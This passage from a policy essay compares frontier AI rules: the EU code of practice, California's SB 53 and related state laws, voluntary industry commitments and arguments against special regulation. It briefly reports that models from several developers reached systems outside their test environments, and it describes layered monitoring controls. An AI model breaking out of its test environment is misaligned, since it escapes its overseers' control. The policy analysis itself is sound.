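The Act allows a developer to do all its evaluations internally. Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The evaluators must have enough access, time and computing power to test it properly.

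One exception covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the code's full assessment, but one released before the code was published also counts if nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception mostly helps cheaper or smaller versions of existing models, and a model that sets new records in a dangerous field should not qualify.

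The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed without one, but must count the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a larger gap, because few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model for biological risks, and a developer has little reason to want more of them.

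The first draft went further and named the AI Office itself as a possible tester before deployment, The Decoder reported. Even the softer final wording caused a heated argument. Companies objected that it went beyond the Act, and Bengio replied that they should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The companies had a point, since the Act does not mention compulsory outside testing for these models. But Bengio had the better argument about incentives, because a company that has already promised a launch date is poorly placed to judge whether its evidence justifies the launch.

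### Why sign, and who refused

Signing the EU code of practice simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in other ways, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. In the code's first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that observers expected signatories to receive smaller fines.

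Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. Only a formal European technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for these duties. A signatory can also withdraw from the code at any time, although its duties under the Act would remain.

Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI said that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental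 to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as signatories.

The Trump administration exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, since Meta refused, but the accusation is partly right. A company that refuses to sign may still have to explain, measure by measure, how its own practices compare with the code. The code is therefore a benchmark even for the companies that rejected it, which helps treat companies equally but weakens the claim that the code is purely voluntary.

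### The lighter American version

American states have adopted much lighter versions of the same idea. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they protect unreleased model weights. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious incidents, and they must not punish employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have a similar structure. The table compares them with SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

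| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers and outside evaluators |
| Independent evaluation | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Required |
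| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The two Californian texts differ most in how they treat a model that looks dangerous. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued. SB 53 has no such ban and instead requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so the law's strength depends on what the developer puts in that framework. SB 1047 would also have made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even staunch European supporters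 of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

Early or intermediate versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included outside evaluation, but legislators took it out, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois, which has the fewest frontier developers of the three states to oppose such a rule, kept it, and its law is the strictest of the three on this point.

The state laws also define disaster more narrowly than Europe does. They focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control, and loss of control over a model. The harm must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the European code, developers must report even a single death that involves a model, and they must also consider large-scale manipulation.

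In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which was close to an argument for the European approach of classifying AI by use.

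Newsom's concern about small models does not explain very well why he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also selects models by size, and it applies its main duties only to developers with large revenues, so it leaves out more of the small models that worried him. The difference was that SB 53 put a lighter burden on the companies, many of which had campaigned against SB 1047. Newsom could fairly answer that the public expects less protection from a disclosure law, so the law creates less false security when it misses something.

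### "Trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report on what should replace it. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), supplied the theory behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, is the fullest recent defence of risk-tiered rules. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the European code, which helps explain why the two systems are similar.

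The argument rests on an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Public bodies then check whether the companies' claims are true. If the evidence shows that a precaution is failing, legislators can write a firmer rule with more confidence.

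This is a sensible way to regulate something nobody yet understands well, and it suits the current state of testing better than a licence that depends on a pass mark. But SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A company can comply without letting any outsider evaluate its model. Incidents come to light only if the company notices them, recognises that they are reportable and reports them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents, and they describe the law as a first step.

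Some of the writers and advisers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works for California's emergency management office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make the argument wrong, but they illustrate how few independent verifiers there are.

### Do the tiers fit general-purpose models?

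The oldest criticism of the European system is that nobody can classify a general-purpose model by its use. Negotiators effectively conceded this in 2023 when they gave models their own tiers. That settled how to classify the models, but it left difficulties where the model tiers meet the tiers based on use.

An office manager might paste 200 job applications into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. Hiring is a high-risk use, even though nobody has sold a hiring tool. Under the Act, someone who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a developer, including risk management and technical documentation. Few office managers will probably know this. The model's developer cannot prevent every such use, and the documents it must supply under Article 53 go to companies building products, so they don't help an ordinary user.

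A second gap concerns models that never reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Several of the 2026 incidents involved agents that developers were still testing. The code requires signatories to assess risks during development, but this helps only when the developer has signed and intends to sell the model in Europe. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own research could fall outside much of the system.

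These are faults in the boundaries. Legislators could fix the second by extending the duties to internal use, as the FRONTIER Act in Congress would do. The office manager is a harder case, because any rule that reliably caught that use would require someone to monitor what people type into chatbots.

### Are the duties too vague?

CSIS describes the four top-tier duties as "broadly worded", with no details on how to comply. A company required to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" cannot work out from that wording what it must do. This vagueness matters more in tiered law than in a voluntary code, because one of the main attractions of tiered law is that companies know their obligations in advance.

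Defenders say the legislators were vague on purpose. A statute that prescribed the best tests of 2023 would probably be useless now. Amending an EU law takes years, whereas the AI Office can update a code much faster. Most health and safety law works similarly, with a general duty in the statute and the practical details in guidance.

The code removes a good deal of the uncertainty by specifying reporting deadlines and the contents of the model report fairly precisely. But it leaves open the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Each developer defines its own tiers and justifies its own criteria, and much of the rest depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines broadly as suitable and necessary for the intended purpose.

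Two companies could run the same biology test, get the same score and make opposite decisions about release while both following the code, because the law requires each company to have a threshold and defend it but does not set a common one. The AI Office sees every signatory's unredacted framework, so it is well placed to notice when one company's limits are much looser than the others'. Until it challenges a company on those grounds, developers will still largely control the thresholds, which are the most important part of the European system.

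### The Omnibus delay

The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

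According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready and many national authorities were not in place. Enforcing the rules anyway would have meant punishing companies for failing to meet standards that officials had not finished. This is a convincing reason for delay in the summer of 2026, but it also reflects badly on how officials used the previous two years. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little over one that gambled on a postponement, so companies will have less reason to believe the next deadline.

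The Omnibus also strengthened part of the Act. From 2 December 2026, it banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, covering both systems made for the purpose and those without adequate safeguards. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules for the use tiers, the Act's original focus, therefore mostly do not apply yet, while the tiers for general-purpose models, which three governments tried to keep out of the Act, are in operation.

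For high-risk uses, the delay is longer than the new dates suggest. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the high-risk requirements.

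## The case for voluntary codes

Supporters of voluntary codes dislike how slow legislation is, and the Omnibus delay is an example. The rules for high-risk uses will start to apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed them, whereas the White House obtained its first list of commitments within three months of meeting the companies' leaders. The White House did not need a legislature to vote on the list or have to wait for a technical standard.

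Supporters also value voluntary codes because they can change quickly. Defenders of the EU's Code of Practice claim the same advantage. Many of the people who best understand how frontier models fail work for the companies that build them, so signatories are likely to be the first to notice that a test needs replacing. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have been key to improving safety. It suggests that voluntary initiatives could make similar use of frontier developers' expertise and resources.

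Voluntary codes can apply across borders more easily than laws. The first 16 signatories of the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, six countries that seem unlikely to pass the same statute.

Many supporters see a code mainly as a trial run for law. Companies try out a practice, and legislators can later require the parts that worked. Microsoft's December 2026 proposal for compulsory testing similarly advises governments to build on practices already emerging in the industry. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls voluntary commitments a better starting point than people might think, but expects stronger measures to be needed soon.

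Others treat self-regulation as a solution in its own right. An IAPP article claimed that the 2023 White House commitments reaffirmed that self-regulation was viable in such a young field. That claim was premature, since the companies had only just made their promises. Companies can also agree quickly to things they already do. New York University's Stern School of Business pointed out that all the signatories surely tested their products before release anyway. Testing by outsiders was new, but the commitments did not specify who would do it or what criteria they would use.

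### What companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version of the list, contains eight promises. Some are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Operative wording | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on new models | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | Yes, because the reports are public |
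| Reward people who find flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | Yes |
| Label AI-generated images and sound | "develop robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" | Yes, once the company has built a system, but there is no deadline for building one |
| Test for dangerous abilities | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Partly: a reader can see that tests took place, but not how hard the testers tried |
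| Share information | "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | Partly: a forum is visible, but anything a company withholds from it is not |
| Protect unreleased weights | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | No, unless the company lets someone inspect its security |
| Study harm to society | "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | No, because the text sets no budget or other measure |
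| Tackle major problems such as climate change | "help address society's greatest challenges" | No, because almost any useful project would count |

Outsiders can most easily check companies' promises to publish information. Promises about testing and security matter more for preventing a catastrophe, but the public mostly has to take a company's word that it is keeping them.

The September text also extended the promises about particular models to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. In July they had covered only models more powerful than anything yet released. The eight new companies included Adobe, Salesforce and Stability AI. These three were not building rivals to GPT-4, so they would probably have promised very little under the July wording.

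GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* identified two omissions in the July commitments. The labelling promise did not cover AI-generated text, so it would not address written disinformation. The companies also did not explain how they would decide whether to release a model or publish its weights. A signatory could therefore test a model, report alarming results and release it anyway without breaking its commitments.

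Canada's code, also from September 2023, went further in one respect by calling for third-party audits of generative systems before their release to the public. Developers of these systems were also to describe the types of data used in training and make sure nobody could mistake a chatbot for a human, and an outsider could check both fairly easily. The early signatories were mostly Canadian firms, such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus, so the code had little influence on the companies at the frontier.

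The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Many closely match the White House promises, including those on outside testing, public reports, security and watermarks. Under the code, developers should also disclose their policies for managing risk, keep looking for misuse after release, support international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments wrote the code for any organisation to follow, and did not announce it with a list of companies. Since 2025 companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Readers can use these to compare companies, although each company describes its own practices.

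The American and Canadian governments presented their codes as stopgaps until legislation passed. None did, so both codes have lasted much longer than intended.

### Seoul and the safety framework

At the Seoul summit, companies promised for the first time as a group to say in advance what would make them stop developing or deploying a model (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

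The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. A company might decide, for example, that none of its models should give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. It would then test how close each model came to that threshold, both before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model reached the threshold, the company would add safeguards and go ahead only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. If no safeguard was good enough, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

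That is a much stronger promise than anything on the White House list. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a well-written framework gives outsiders something specific to hold a company to. But each company chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has stayed below them. It may also revise its approach later if it publicly explains why. Supporters consider this flexibility a strength because nobody in 2024 knew where the thresholds should be, but it also allows a company to change a threshold that its model is about to cross.

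Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind by the time of the Seoul summit. After the Seoul commitments, other developers had to do the same or explain why they hadn't. Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. By then 20 organisations had signed the commitments, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which also said that speakers in Paris emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks. The deadline thus had some effect even though political interest in safety was fading. These publications do not show how well companies have followed their frameworks.

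### From published frameworks to SB 53

California provides the best evidence that a code can prepare the way for a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written to advise Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, could build on existing practice because most of the leading developers had already published frameworks. SB 53 followed three months later. Legislators wrote in its opening findings that major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was not good enough. The law therefore made frameworks compulsory for large developers.

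SB 53 added fairly little work for companies that had kept their Seoul promises, which probably helps explain why it met less resistance than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. However, the law does not include the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot control.

Other voluntary codes have had mixed results. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, compares two from the Obama years. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a voluntary framework for cybersecurity. Two years later, officials reorganised the annual audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 a presidential order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and those that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets. The framework then spread to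 government contractors, and states such as Ohio gave companies that followed it a legal defence in lawsuits over data breaches.

The other example, the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, began in 2012 as a set of principles that President Obama promised to turn into law. His administration drafted a bill in 2015. Industry called it too strict and privacy groups called it too weak, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

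Liu attributes this to the government's control over the agencies' budgets, which it did not have over Facebook or Google. She thinks AI is closer to the cybersecurity case, because the government buys a lot of AI and companies value the prestige of its contracts. This may be too optimistic. The NIST framework is still voluntary for most private companies that run critical infrastructure, so its clearest success was in binding the government itself. SB 53 also did not depend on procurement. It went through a state legislature in the ordinary way, a route that failed for privacy in Congress.

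### The White House commitment of September 2026

The newest American code has two names. Mascellino and Basu call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's new term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are almost certainly the same document. In both cases, the text has four parts and was signed after a meeting with Trump on 29 September by the same six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In December, two reports based on the same Semafor story gave the same deadlines, but one linked them to the accord and the other to the Joint Commitment.

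The text fills a single page and describes four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
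4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else.

Banks and other large companies organise their risk management in much the same way. The 2023 commitments mostly covered what a company should do to a model, whereas these cover who inside and outside the company checks that it has done so. That is sensible after a summer in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments. But these commitments include no promise like the one made in Seoul to withhold a model. If an auditor reported that the controls had failed, the company would have promised only to fix the problem.

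The September text had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

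Outsiders will be able to check most of the December promises, since a company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't, but judging the quality of the audit will be much harder. Stan notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so "agreed" seems a more accurate word.

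The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because audit firms that do the work properly will otherwise lose business to those that don't. Auditors stand to gain from such rules, but the argument is sound, because a company that wants a clean report before a product launch has a strong incentive to choose a lenient auditor.

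The most favourable assessment comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally distrusts regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) writes that the commitment charts a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI and is "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment's text leaves several open: who qualifies as an auditor, what standard a model has to meet, whether the public will see the results, and what applies to developers that never signed. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, nor has any Chinese company.

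### The Dumfries House Principles

Microsoft did sign the next code, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation produced ten principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles, and the companies signed them in early December 2026.

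According to LaCasse, the companies promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, fairness, prudence and human dignity. It is unclear whether the document binds anyone. It is a weaker safety measure than the Seoul commitments of two and a half years earlier, because it is hard to see what test result would show that a company had broken a promise of prudence. It may be more useful politically, because a minister who later proposes a law on human control of AI can point out that the main developers have already endorsed the idea.

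### What might make a company keep its word

Supporters of voluntary codes most often argue that companies will comply to protect their reputations. Liu writes that, officially, only reputation pushes companies to follow a voluntary framework. This pressure should work best for promises that outsiders can check. A company that doesn't publish a model report is embarrassed within days, but weak protection of unreleased weights doesn't hurt its reputation until a thief exploits it.

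Other companies may notice what the public cannot. The September signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which could put pressure on a company that lags behind. The nuclear industry has gone further. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad grade can raise insurance premiums. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes something similar for AI, a mutual insurer through which frontier developers would share the cost of one another's accidents. This would give them a financial reason to enforce standards and review one another's incidents.

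The nuclear comparison has limits, though. American utilities mostly do not compete nationally, and they knew that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants. A federal regulator also oversaw them. AI developers compete fiercely, and one company's accident may send its customers to a rival. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* asks whether independent parties can assess if companies are meeting their commitments, and argues for independent self-regulation rather than only letting the government look at models. BBB National Programs runs such schemes for other industries, so it has an interest in recommending them. But an independent body would not depend on rivals being willing to expose one another.

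Customers can also impose conditions. A government could refuse to buy from a developer that has not had an audit, which would make the voluntary audit compulsory for anyone who wants the contract. Private buyers may do the same. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive said that large companies already favour vendors with disciplined testing, and that a voluntary federal review could steer more business towards such vendors. This gives developers a good reason to avoid faults that would hurt their customers, but less reason to prevent a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, because the harm would fall on people other than the buyer.

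Investors have become more important as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus, according to Basu. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about how it manages such a risk, so a safety promise repeated in a prospectus can have legal consequences. But investors also want growth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

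Consumer-protection law may let officials punish false promises, but the threat of new law probably does more to persuade companies to adopt voluntary codes. In July 2023 the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the companies' promises alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Companies could expect rules on the same subjects and had a chance to influence them by showing what was practical.

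The threat of legislation can also fade once companies have signed. The September accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but its supporters already disagree about how much that means. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that he treated the matter as settled. Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, so in September a company had little to fear from Congress if it signed and then did nothing. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and the companies' internal standards fall due.

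## The case against special rules for frontier models

Frontier developers are already subject to many laws. Fraud, negligence, unlawful discrimination and computer intrusion have the same legal consequences whether or not the person responsible used AI. Opponents of frontier-specific rules want governments to enforce existing laws properly and add new ones only where they find a real gap. Most of them would accept a voluntary code but oppose a licensing requirement.

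Opponents of special rules argue that harm comes from what people do with a model, and that banks, hospitals and employers already have regulators who understand those fields. The British government took this view in July 2022, when it wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how ministers told existing regulators to act with a light touch. The government had conceded a year earlier that regulators might contradict one another or duplicate work.

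Even for biological weapons, which seem the hardest case for this argument, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that tighter rules for the laboratories that supply bioweapon production may work better than rules for models. An attacker who gets advice from any chatbot still needs materials and equipment.

Opponents also fear that early rules will lock in mistaken ideas. ChatGPT made the AI Act's original categories look dated before the Act had passed, and today's categories may not last any longer.

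The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the arguments about competition most forcefully. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He wanted large AI companies to build as fast as they could, but not to form a "government-protect[ed] cartel" shielded from start-ups and open-source projects. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a financial stake in the question.

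These ideas became American policy in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described a race for global dominance and called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It proposed directing federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. In December an executive order set the goal of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025).

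The administration never favoured leaving frontier models completely alone. Even its Action Plan called for the government to evaluate them for national security risks, and six months after the December order the administration was restricting releases itself.

### Objections to licences and objections to everything

Many of the best-known objections from 2023 concern licensing, and people often cite them against much lighter rules. The table separates the two.

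| Objection | Force against a disclosure law such as SB 53 | Force against approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law covers harmful uses | Considerable, if victims can identify who harmed them | The same |
| Early rules fix mistakes in place | Moderate, because companies write their own frameworks | Strong, because a licence needs a standard to pass |
| Fixed costs favour large firms | Weak, if small firms are exempt | Strong, if every entrant must wait and pay |
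| Foreign rivals gain ground | Weak, because publishing a document delays little | Depends on the length of the wait |
| Officials cannot judge the models | Weak | Strong |
| Governments may demand favours in return for consent | Very weak | Strong |

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023 by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to monitor data centres. As training costs fell, they would have to monitor ever smaller ones. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a compute threshold would delay this problem by a few years at most. They also warned that if thousands of products relied on a handful of licensed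 models, a single flaw could affect them all.

In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) makes a political objection to government approval of AI models. China's registration scheme for chatbots began as a light requirement but became a licence once officials started withholding registration. Loesel argues that an American government with the same veto could ask for protection against cyberattacks this year and for politically agreeable answers later. Loesel works at the free-market James Madison Institute but supports voluntary testing by CAISI.

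Guha and colleagues are sceptical of mandatory disclosure, registration and audits as well as licences. They note that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States take government jobs, and that auditors may rubber-stamp the companies that pay them. But they also recommend government supervision of auditors and incident reporting, which could be compulsory, so their work gives little support to the view that no new rules are needed.

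### Who gains from regulation?

Andreessen used an old theory of regulation to explain why AI companies were asking for it. During Prohibition, he said, sincere "Baptists" campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers stood to profit from the ban (Fortune, 2023). In his analogy, the people frightened of an AI catastrophe are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that rules might favor large developers even without bad faith, because legislators lack expertise and turn to the firms they mean to regulate.

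Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency fits well with the theory that large AI companies seek regulation to protect themselves from competition, but later events fit it less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and in August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign group with more than $100 million to fight state AI rules. Companies don't usually spend that much to fight rules that benefit them. The theory may still explain the content of the laws that passed, since large developers had strong reasons to prefer SB 53's disclosures to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

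The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers better evidence that uniform duties can help the largest firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect in 2018, sites were using about 15 percent fewer suppliers. Concentration among the suppliers had risen by about 17 percent, and Google had lost less business than its smaller rivals.

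But that law applies to almost everyone who handles personal data. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can grow very large before it has to meet them.

### What compliance costs

The most widely quoted European estimates of compliance costs cover high-risk uses of AI and predate the AI Act's passage. The think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared them for the European Commission in 2021. They listed the tasks that the draft law would create, estimated the hours for each and multiplied by a wage. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated compliance costs of about €29,000 a year. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

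The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used these estimates to forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. The CEPS researchers objected that their highest figures applied only to companies with no suitable procedures already in place, and that only a minority of AI systems would count as high-risk. Their objection is convincing, but the set-up cost is still a serious problem for a company with ten employees.

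None of these figures covers the duties on a frontier developer. The closest American estimate concerns an early version of New York's RAISE Act. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots how long compliance would take, and their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. The method is weak because chatbots have no experience of compliance work, but the range is at least plausible for a law that requires developers to write and publish documents. SB 53 requires similar documents. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, or about a tenth of one percent of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

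Paperwork is probably the smaller part of the cost in Europe, because the EU's Code of Practice also calls for extensive testing and strong security. Careful developers would pay for much of this anyway, so an estimate should include only the extra spending the law causes, plus the cost of delay. If the evaluations hold up a model that competitors will surpass within months, the lost sales could easily exceed the testers' salaries.

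### Products that reached Europe late

Opponents of regulation often cite AI products that reached Europeans late or not at all. These cases are real, but the best-documented ones mostly involve laws other than rules for frontier models.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain | GDPR |
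| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024; arrived in March 2025 | GDPR, over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived on iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Withheld from 2024 | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation; Axios reported that the GDPR was the problem |

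The Digital Markets Act is a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their systems to rivals. Apple said this would endanger users' privacy, but the European Commission disagreed. A company that blames a regulator for a late launch may also have commercial reasons for the delay, such as translation work or a shortage of computing power.

All five delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply, so they cannot show how much delay the frontier rules cause. They are still good evidence that European law can keep AI products from Europeans, and they make it reasonable to fear another layer of rules.

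### Peltzman and the price of caution

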